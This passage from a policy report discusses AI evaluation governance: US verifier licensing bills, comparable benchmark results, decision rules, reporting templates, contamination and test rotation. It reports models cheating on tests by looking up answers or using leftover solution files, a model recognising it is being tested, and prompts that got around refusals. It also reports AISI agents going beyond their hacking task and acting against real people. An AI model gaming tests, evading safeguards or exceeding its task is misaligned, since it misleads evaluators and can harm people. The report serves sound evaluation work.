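The first step nearly decides who should write the weapons test. If the work needs classified information and deep access to the model, few bodies besides a government institute can do it. Dozens of organisations could write the fee test, so the choice depends on speed, cost and independence. Independence matters less than usual here because a bank can check the test against its own fee schedule in an afternoon. But a bank has less reason to look for errors in its own favour, so a consumer group or regulator should help decide which errors count.

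Who should write a test depends on more than its subject. Thurnherr and colleagues reach a different answer for another biological test, which measures whether a model's explanations of unclassified information make people better at tasks that could lead to a weapon. The test requires biologists and volunteers, but no security clearance and usually no special access to the model. They recommend funding several third parties to develop it, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. The answer could change again if the developer planned to release the model openly. Anyone could then retrain it for harmful purposes, so whoever writes the test would need to be able to retrain it in the same way.

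### Independent verification organisations

Governments can also set a goal and let private firms compete to find the best way to measure it. This is the idea behind independent verification organisations. Fathom argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write perfect, permanent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, likewise prefers licensing verifiers to putting detailed technical standards into law.

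Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked out the idea in detail in a discussion draft for the US House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law's passage if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The verifier would report on the developer every six months. Developers of such models with revenue between $50 million and $500 million would have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new model and reporting critical safety incidents. The bank's supplier is probably too small for either set of duties. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, reports that states are building voluntary markets for everyday risks such as unreliable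 business agents. These would suit the supplier better.

To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan to CAISI with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and explain how it would keep them up to date. CAISI's director could grant the licence only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks. CAISI could later revoke the licence if the firm's methods became obsolete, if the firm departed from its plan, or if models it had verified turned out to be too risky.

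The draft splits up the four jobs. Congress names the risk, which is an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The event must also involve a model that helps to make a weapon, acts criminally without human oversight or escapes control. The verifiers design and revise the tests under CAISI's supervision.

The draft's weak point is its threshold, which defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model speeds up drug research but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause an epidemic. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many lives the drugs would save, how many the epidemic would take and whether the same people would gain and lose. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree. Congress would supply only this formula, although the Washington Examiner piece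 credits the proposal with putting the government in charge of acceptable risk. CAISI would have to decide what the formula means in practice while judging licence applications, which could make a question of values look like a technical one. The Commerce Department could avoid this by using its power under the draft to issue rules on thresholds after public comment.

The draft would establish CAISI by law, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to verifiers and large developers. CAISI would also evaluate American and foreign systems, catalogue existing metrics and test whether they work, write voluntary guidelines and publish summaries of the verifiers' findings. The whole scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

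### Legal protection and the risk of lenient verifiers

The draft would limit lawsuits against verifiers. If a model that a licensed verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity would not cover the developer. Other versions of the idea have been more generous to developers. For example, California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims.

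A practical reason to protect verifiers from liability is that claims after a single catastrophe could bankrupt almost any testing firm, so few would enter the business without protection. Thurnherr and colleagues also see uncertainty about liability as an obstacle for outside evaluators, and suggest that government institutes could take on the liability temporarily. Protecting developers is harder to justify, because a developer can make its model safer and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to do more than the verifier requires.

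Critics of this approach worry that verifiers would compete on leniency. Suppose one licensed firm has skilled attackers probe an AI model for six weeks, and another does so for only one. A developer in a hurry will prefer the second. Ordinary auditors are also tempted to interpret results leniently to win clients, but these verifiers would write their own metrics, so they could make the test itself easier too. Thurnherr and colleagues make a similar point about any evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies.

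Fathom answers that all the verifiers would be held to one public standard and be accountable for real-world outcomes. This could work well for everyday harms, because a verifier will soon have a bad record if it approves agents that misquote fees. Catastrophes are too rare to provide this feedback. If a lax test left a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the verifier would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

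Under the draft, CAISI could act before a disaster by refusing a weak plan, ordering another audit to check a verifier's findings or revoking a licence. To do this well, it would need excellent testers of its own, though one attraction of private verifiers is that the government needs fewer testers. The draft also directs CAISI to set minimum requirements for audits. Including a core set of tests in these requirements would help, because firms could then compete by adding tests but not by making the core set easier.

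### The bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft for comment on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". That week OpenAI published its own blueprint, which also proposed a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would override state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

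In July the two representatives moved the verification scheme into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Verifiers would still propose their own metrics, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license the verifiers. A developer would need a verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Developers in the tier below would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework, which is much easier to check than whether the framework is good enough.

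Two changes address leniency by verifiers. If a client's model proved too risky, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the bill better than the draft but still in need of major changes.

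The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952, 2026), which four senators from both parties introduced in February, would give CAISI a smaller role. CAISI's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, which formal standards organisations could then use. It would give technical advice on methods but leave others to set the threshold.

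The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the last action that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Other AI bills got through committee over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

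## Writing tests that give comparable results

Two competent testers can evaluate the same AI model and report scores that nobody can compare, because they used different questions or ran the model differently. The public record suggests this is common and that readers usually can't find out why the scores differ.

### How fragmented is the public record?

Much of the evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which combined about 102,000 reported results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from public leaderboards, direct contributions and a community repository that converts the output of common testing programs into one format. These sources often use different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so the researchers wrote software to match the names. They then flagged missing information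 and conflicting scores.

Of 50,461 records, each covering one combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Most records needed only the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of its output. Records for tests of AI agents also had to name the testing software and give the plan and limits for the test. In the 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained neither setting, while outsiders filled in 16.6% of the fields on average.

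The 96.5% figure shows that an outsider can't repeat the test from the public record. It may understate the problem, because a record with both settings could still lack the exact prompt. Many of the testers probably have the settings in their own logs, so the figure doesn't mean they did bad work.

The study also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so a reader usually has no second score to check against. But the developer was the only source for just 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 98.2% figure also counts obscure models equally with famous ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5, for which nineteen organisations had reported results.

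When several organisations reported scores for the same model, benchmark and metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range (five points on a scale from 0 to 100) in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9%. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 70 problems, which is far too large to be due to chance.

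The 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the record, so they don't show that half of all AI test results are unreliable. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower rate, 7.2%, for the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party. At least 700 of those pairs contain none of the 181 groups, so they had little chance of showing a disagreement.

Some of the disagreements may also be spurious. Results can differ by more than the 5% limit by chance, and on a benchmark with 30 questions, two answers are enough to exceed it. The matching software identified benchmarks correctly only 77.4% of the time in a sample of 200, so it may have paired results from different tests. In one case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge benchmark and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two organisations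 may have tested different ones.

The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for, but this figure needs even more care than the other three. They had detailed descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark was bound to be one without a description. The low figure partly reflects how many descriptions their source had produced so far.

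### Three kinds of fragmentation

Scores can be hard to compare because assessors use different tests for the same property. To measure how often the bank's agent leaks balances, one assessor might impersonate customers, and another might hide instructions in emails that the agent reads. Leak rates of 1% on the first test and 4% on the second could both be correct. No formula converts one into the other, so a bank choosing between two agents needs results for both on the same test.

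Testers may also run the same test under different settings. In November 2024, government institutes from the US, UK and Singapore reported on their first joint testing exercise, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The international network of institutes later ran joint exercises on ten languages and on AI agents. In the agent exercise, nine members ran public benchmarks on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. They focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on the scores, because the methods were still new.

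Selective reporting is harder to detect, because readers never see the missing results. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%. A developer that runs five separate tests of 200 questions each and publishes only the best result can expect to publish a score of about 54%, even if that test is sound. The advance registration that Thurnherr and colleagues suggest would solve this problem, but agreeing on settings would not.

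Having several tests for one property can be useful. Suppose every assessor used the same 500 questions about bank fees, and the answer key still contained last year's fees. The assessors would all agree on the same wrong result. An assessor with separately written questions would get a different score, and somebody would investigate. This works only if the tests are independent and the assessors publish enough detail for others to trace the difference.

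Organisations also have different needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, describes a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own goals. A bank with many elderly customers might learn more from such an assessment than from a standard test, but couldn't compare the result with another bank's. A standard can allow for both standard and tailored tests by requiring a common core and letting assessors add their own. Assessors should report the core and additional results separately. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists reporting each evaluation separately among the points on which the network's members agree.

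### A shared protocol

The network's July 2026 guidance is a good starting point for a shared protocol. It builds on NIST's January draft on automated benchmarks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that agreement among the institutes should make evaluations more comparable.

The guidance has two limits. It covers tests that software grades automatically, and leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results. The members plan to work on agents next. NIST is extending its own guidance too. On 24 November it released a draft for comment, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". CAISI's web page now bears the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and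 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

The other limit, which matters more for comparability, is that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record and justify their choices on many settings but doesn't tell them what to choose. Two evaluators could follow all of this advice and still produce scores that can't be compared, though readers would be able to see why. To get comparable scores, a standard for a particular test has to specify those settings.

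Suppose a standard-setting body wants developers to add safeguards to any model that can find security flaws in at least half of the programs it examines. The body would first define "finding a flaw", which could mean pointing to the faulty code, explaining how an attacker could exploit it or writing a working attack. A model might be good at one of these and poor at another, so the protocol should pick one or score them separately. It should also list what the test leaves out. In this example, the model receives a program's source code and must identify the flaw and explain it.

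The body then has to justify the tasks. The network recommends documenting what a benchmark claims to measure, inspecting its questions by hand and checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard. The programs should also be varied, because 200 programs by one company may share the same quirks. Giving human experts the same programs helps, because a score of 50% means something different if professionals score 20% than if they score 90%. The body should keep the programs secret, as in any held-out test.

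According to the network, scoring should always follow the same rules, but the way the model produces its answers can depend on the purpose of the test. Using the same prompt to elicit answers from every model can be unfair, because it may suit one model and work poorly for another. The body in this example wants to know what each model can do at its best, so it would do better to fix the amount of effort, such as 40 hours of an engineer's time and a set computing budget for each model, and let the engineer adapt the prompt.

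The engineer must do this work on different programs from those in the final test. Otherwise the prompt may fit the peculiarities of the test programs and produce a score that the model couldn't match on new ones. As a starting point, the network suggests looking closely at two to five tasks, using 70% to 80% of the programs for tuning and saving the rest for the final test. If 20% are saved, a final test of 200 programs requires 1,000 in total. The network adds that a large collection doesn't need such a large share for tuning.

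Several other settings can move a model across the threshold. If a model has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw on each attempt, it has about a 66% chance of finding it at least once in three independent attempts, so the number of attempts allowed determines whether it scores above or below 50%. The protocol should also fix how long the model may reason and name the company that runs the model, because some providers compress models to save money, which can make them less capable.

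The body also has to decide how many times the model will attempt each program. A model may give different answers to the same question, even with the temperature set to zero. Repeated runs show how much its answers vary, which depends on the task. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces CAISI's statistical guidance, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent from run to run on questions about small tables of data than on questions about logical fallacies, so repeated runs would improve the measurement more on the fallacy questions. A small trial can reveal such differences before the evaluator pays for the full test.

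After the test, someone has to read the transcripts, because models sometimes score well without solving the task, for example by searching for the answer online or finding a solution file that the testers left behind. Suppose a model succeeds on 108 of the 200 programs, or 54%, but the transcripts show that it looked up ten of the answers. If those ten count as failures, the score falls to 49%. If the evaluator removes them from the test, the score is 98 out of 190, or 52%. The protocol should specify which method to use before anyone knows the score, since the choice determines whether the model crosses the threshold.

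Cheating is easier to identify when the rules are clear. NIST recommends closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules in the prompt and standardising what agents may do on each benchmark. If one evaluator allows internet searches and another forbids them, the same search counts as cheating in only one of the tests.

Transcripts can also show that a model misread the instructions, refused to answer or wrote that it was being tested. Software can search thousands of transcripts for these problems, but people should check a sample of its decisions, as they should when an AI model grades the answers. In the network's joint exercise on languages, the reliability of AI graders varied, so a grader that works well in English may need a separate check in Swahili.

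### A score of 54% and a threshold of 50%

If the transcripts show no cheating, the model's 54% stands, but the evaluator still has to estimate how much the score might differ on another set of similar programs. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.54 × 0.46/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 47% to 61%, so the model's true rate could plausibly be above or below the threshold.

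With 2,000 tasks, the standard error would be 1.1 points and the interval would be about 52% to 56%, entirely above the 50% threshold. Ten times as many tasks make the interval only about three times narrower. If the score stayed at 54%, about 600 tasks would be just enough to put the whole interval above 50%.

As with the bank's 3% limit on errors, the outcome depends on the decision rule. The body could choose among several:

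| When the developer must add safeguards | Scores that trigger this with 200 tasks | 54% with 200 tasks | 54% with 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the score is at least 50% | 50% or more | Yes | Yes |
| Unless the whole interval is below 50% | More than 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Only if the whole interval is above 50% | 57% or more | No | Yes |
| After further testing if the interval spans 50% | 57% or more; from 43.5% to 56.5%, test again | Test again | Yes |

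The choice of rule depends on which error would be worse, which statistics can't determine. If missing a dangerous model would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, the body should require safeguards unless the whole interval is below 50%. A bank that wants an agent to settle at least half of its customers' enquiries without help might instead buy only if the whole interval is above 50%. Whoever has the authority to set the threshold should also choose the rule, because changing the rule can matter as much as moving the threshold by several points.

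The rule also affects how much testing developers want. If safeguards are required only when the whole interval is above 50%, a developer benefits from a small test, which gives a wide interval. A model that found flaws in 14 of 20 programs would score 70%, but its interval would run from just under 50% to 90%, so the developer could avoid the safeguards. This rule therefore needs a minimum number of tasks. Requiring safeguards unless the whole interval is below 50% gives developers the opposite incentive. A model that scored 45% on 200 tasks would need safeguards, but if the developer paid for a test of 2,000 tasks and the score stayed the same, the interval would be about 43% to 47% and the model would no longer need them.

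If the rule requires further testing, it should fix the number of extra tasks in advance. An evaluator who adds a few tasks at a time and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50% will make mistakes more often than the 95% confidence level implies. The rule also has to specify what happens if the interval still includes the threshold after the extra tasks.

Running 200 tasks ten times each is not equivalent to running 2,000 different tasks. NIST distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose the model always finds the flaw in 108 of the programs and never finds it in the other 92. Every run would give exactly 54%, so the evaluator would know almost perfectly what the model's benchmark accuracy was, and it would be above 50%. But these 200 programs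 might be easier or harder than the wider set, so the model's generalised accuracy could still be anywhere from about 47% to 61%. The standard has to specify which kind of accuracy the threshold refers to. For a decision about what the model could do to other people's software, generalised accuracy is what matters.

Even generalised accuracy applies only to programs like those in the test. If the 200 programs come in 20 groups of ten near-copies, they provide much less information than 200 unrelated programs, and the simple formula makes the interval too narrow. CAISI's guidance proposes a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the capability of each AI model. In data from 22 AI models, it often gave more precise estimates than simple averages. It can also help evaluators find faulty questions, though it relies on more assumptions about the data.

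Confidence intervals also don't account for systematic errors. If a grader wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers, a model that finds 54% of the flaws will score about 49%. Adding tasks would only narrow the interval around the wrong score, so the checks on elicitation, transcripts and grading have to come before the calculation.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on a test of 100 questions. Their intervals overlap, so the second model may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can learn more by comparing their answers one by one. The evidence that the second model is better would be stronger if it got every question right that the first did, plus four more, than if the two models got very different questions right.

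### Reporting the result

A reporting template makes it harder to leave out the details that readers need. For the security test, a short report might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the model needs extra safeguards |
| Property | Identifying and explaining a flaw from source code; no working attack required |
| Tasks | 200 secret programs, chosen at random from a varied collection |
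| Model and settings | Exact version and provider; safeguards off; longest reasoning setting; one attempt per program |
| Elicitation | 40 hours of work on 800 other programs |
| Grading | AI grader; experts checked 50 decisions and disagreed with one |
| Transcripts | Software searched all 200 and staff read 40; no cheating found |
| Result | 54% (95% interval 47% to 61%) for similar programs |
| Decision | Safeguards required, because the whole interval is not below 50% |
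| Withheld | The programs, and the prompts that got around refusals |
| Interests | The developer paid for the test; the assessor has no other business with it |

The assessor withholds the programs to keep the test held out, and withholds the prompts because they could help attackers. ISED suggests giving different readers different versions. The public could get a description of the programs and how the assessor chose them. Trusted government bodies could see the prompts, and so could the developer, which needs to fix its safeguards.

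Audit Cards, a template that Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts more emphasis on the people and process behind a result. Auditors use it to report who they are, the scope and methods of the evaluation, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. These details help a reader judge the 54%. An assessor with three days and access only to the model with its safeguards on could easily have missed much of what the model can do.

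The network's members have not agreed on how flexible reporting templates should be. A report on an agent test needs to list the agent's tools, which makes no sense for a multiple-choice test, and a very rigid form may encourage evaluators to do only what it requires. If every evaluator chooses the headings, however, readers will struggle to compare the reports. A reasonable compromise is a short compulsory section, with items such as the model version, number of tasks and interval, followed by sections for particular kinds of test.

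A complete template doesn't prove that the test was good, because a developer could truthfully fill in every row for a test with badly chosen programs. Reuel and colleagues worry that companies will present complete documentation as evidence of quality. Partly for that reason, their system shows readers what is missing rather than giving grades. It provides technical details for researchers and a plain-language summary for policymakers.

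Templates also can't reveal tests that nobody reported. The security test's 54% would look the same if a developer had run the test five times on a model with a true rate of 50% and reported only the best result. Registering tests in advance would reveal the other four runs. The network already considers preregistration good practice, including drafting the report before getting access to the model, so that evaluators decide what to report before they have any results.

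## Updating tests without losing predictability

The 200 programs in the security test won't stay useful for long. Keeping them secret prevents developers from training on them, but models may soon find nearly all the flaws. Once they do, the test will no longer show which model is more capable. The standard-setting body therefore has to keep changing the test while keeping it predictable enough for developers to prepare.

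### How tests wear out

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination as exposure to test material before the test. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on web text, which contains many test questions and discussions of the answers. It can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the second averaged 53.3%.

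The clearest sign of contamination is a model that writes out test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a search for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions and at least one typo. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The search also misses questions that a model has memorised but doesn't recite.

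Developers teach to the test when they train a model on similar tasks, or tune it to the answer format or the grader's preferences, without using the test items themselves. A model trained this way does worse when someone alters the tasks slightly. When the same researchers tested models on 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of each drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

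Memorised tasks would produce a similar drop, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which problem a model has. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have both. In 9 of 63 tasks on another benchmark, it stated grading rules that weren't in its instructions, while its predecessor did so in one task. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions for a musical harmony task, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the grader's tests.

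A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum it allows and it can no longer reliably distinguish them. That maximum can be well below 100% if some tasks are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 failures by its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, and traced 59.4% of them to flaws in the test, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew the recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

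*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 language benchmarks. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio, *R*, then calculates an index, exp(−*R*²), that runs from 0 to 1. Scores of 95% and 93% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions give an index of 0.70, just enough to count as highly saturated. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated or worse.

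That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. To limit the influence of benchmark size, they use the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. With all 10,000, the two-point gap in the example would be about six standard errors and the index would be practically zero. When they used the full numbers for their whole sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks have worn out most than of how many have.

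A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, which none of these signs would necessarily reveal.

### Eight months of simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model then solved Cooling Tower too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

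AISI warned in April that networks without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. It spent five months with the security firm SpecterOps designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

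The test was somewhat easier than AISI intended because a router error gave the models a better starting position, as Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network also had automated protection but no people responding to the attack, and the models' safeguards were off. A version with the router fixed might last longer, but its results would not be directly comparable with the December ones.

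Success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models on Zero Energy, but time and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A standard-setting body can keep a test useful for longer by measuring such differences or by limiting the resources each model may use. AISI sets such a limit on a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, allowing only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle. The limit keeps results comparable over time, which makes it useful for tracking progress. But it also understates what the models can do, so relying on these results to decide whether a model needs safeguards is risky, since an attacker can pay for more tokens.

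A saturated test can still serve as a threshold. If a model needs extra safeguards once it can break into a hardened network, Zero Energy can show whether it has that ability, even when every new model succeeds. It can't show whether a model meets a higher threshold, such as breaking into a network while human defenders respond.

### Holding back tasks and replacing them

The body can publish its method and some sample tasks, so that developers can practise, but keep the scored tasks secret. The main drawback is that outsiders can't look for faults in the scored tasks. A secret benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken might produce misleading scores for years. The body can reduce this risk by paying outside experts to check the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

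Keeping a test secret doesn't stop models from getting better at the skill it measures, and sample tasks make it easier to train models for the test specifically. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much either way.

Secret tasks can also leak through use, because when a tester sends one to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may keep a record of it. The body can respond by replacing used tasks with new ones, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test that hid one wrong option in each multiple-choice question and asked three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to supply it. A model can rarely work out the exact wording of a wrong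 option, so a correct guess suggests that it remembers the question. The models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on older public ones.

Rewording the old tasks is not enough to prevent contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations among the sources of contamination because they keep the original problem's structure. If a model has learned that a particular program fails on negative numbers, renaming the program's variables won't remove that information.

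New tasks cost money, so the body has to decide how quickly to use them up. If it has 1,200 secret tasks, does 12 test runs a year, and retires the 100 tasks used in each run, the tasks would last one year. Replacing them at $500 each would cost $600,000 a year. Using each task three times would make them last three years and cut the cost to $200,000 a year, but it would also triple each task's exposure.

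A leaked task can inflate later scores only if it is reused. Suppose the body goes through the whole bank once a year, and each use carries a 10% risk that a task ends up in the training data of models tested later. On average, 10% of the tasks will have leaked by the second year and 19% by the third. If the models solve half of the fresh tasks and all of the leaked ones, their average score will rise from 50% to 55% and then to almost 60%, even though the models have not improved.

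The body could look for leaks by mixing fresh tasks into each run and comparing scores on the fresh and used tasks. With 50 of each, only a gap of about 20 points would stand out from chance in a single run, so smaller gaps would take several runs to detect. Using each task only once avoids the problem and lets the body publish the tasks soon afterwards, so that outsiders can look for faults and developers get new practice material.

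Larger runs are more precise but use up the bank faster. Doubling each run to 200 tasks would narrow the margin of error from about ten points either way to seven, but empty the bank in six months.

Rotation also makes models harder to compare, because models tested in different months face different tasks. Two equally capable models that each solve half of such tasks would score at least ten points apart about one time in six. The body can reduce this effect by matching the difficulty of each batch or by retesting an older model on the new batch.

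Tasks in a large bank may become too easy before the body has used them. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, the length grows about sixfold in one year and 200-fold in three. Two models released after the estimate were well ahead of the trend. A three-year bank for a skill improving this fast would be mostly useless by the end. The body would do better to write 300 tasks every quarter and make them harder as models improve. Questions about bank fees would stay useful for longer, so a larger stock of them would make sense.

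### Versions, notice and emergencies

Developers don't need a warning every time the body replaces one secret task with a similar one. They do need one if the body changes the tools that a model may use or the score that triggers safeguards. A standard could treat these changes differently, for example like this:

| Change | New version number | Notice | Old and new versions side by side? |
|---|---|---|---|
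| Similar tasks replace used ones | 2.3.1 becomes 2.3.2 | None | No, but the body checks the difficulty |
| New tools, time limit or grading method | 2.3 becomes 2.4 | Three months | Yes, for three months |
| New property or threshold | 2 becomes 3 | Six months | Yes, for six months |
| Emergency change | Next number, marked "emergency" | None; lapses at the next review unless confirmed | As soon as it is safe |

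Version numbers work only if people use them. Reuel and colleagues found that sources name benchmarks and models inconsistently, and only some names include the version. Their reporting system has a field for whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but disclosure is voluntary. A standard could require every report to include both the version number and the status, so that a bank doesn't mistake a score on an abandoned version for a current one.

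Running the old and new versions of a test on the same models shows how the scores relate. Suppose three models score 30%, 50% and 70% on the old version of the security test, and 20%, 35% and 60% on the new one. The old threshold of 50% then corresponds to about 35% on the new test. If the body left the threshold at 50%, the middle model would no longer need safeguards, though nobody had decided to relax the rule. The comparison takes more work because every model must be tested twice. It can also mislead if the old tasks have leaked, since inflated scores on the old version would distort the conversion. The body can guard against this by including models trained before the leak, if they are still available.

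When reviews have fixed dates, such as the first day of every January and July, developers know when to expect changes. Fixed dates also encourage the body to look for problems before anyone complains. However, a test can fail as soon as the day after a review. Zero Energy failed the first time AISI used it. More frequent reviews catch such failures sooner but give developers less time before the rules may change again.

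Some problems are too urgent for a notice period. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most testing could resume around the start of October. A rule requiring three months' notice would have forced AISI to either break it or run tests it considered unsafe. But the agents had internet access because real attackers have it, so results from before and after the restriction may not be comparable.

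The standard should list the triggers for an emergency change in advance. Reasonable triggers are evidence that scored tasks have leaked, a fault that could reverse a result, and harm caused by the test itself. The standard should also require the body to publish its reason for the change and say what happens to developers whose tests it has paused. Without these limits, the body could avoid the notice period by calling any change an emergency.

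The standard needs a rule for retiring tests. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the criteria when designing a benchmark. One possible rule is to stop using a test for comparisons when the top five models' scores are within the margin of error of each other at two reviews in a row. Before retiring a test, the body should check whether faulty tasks are holding the scores down.

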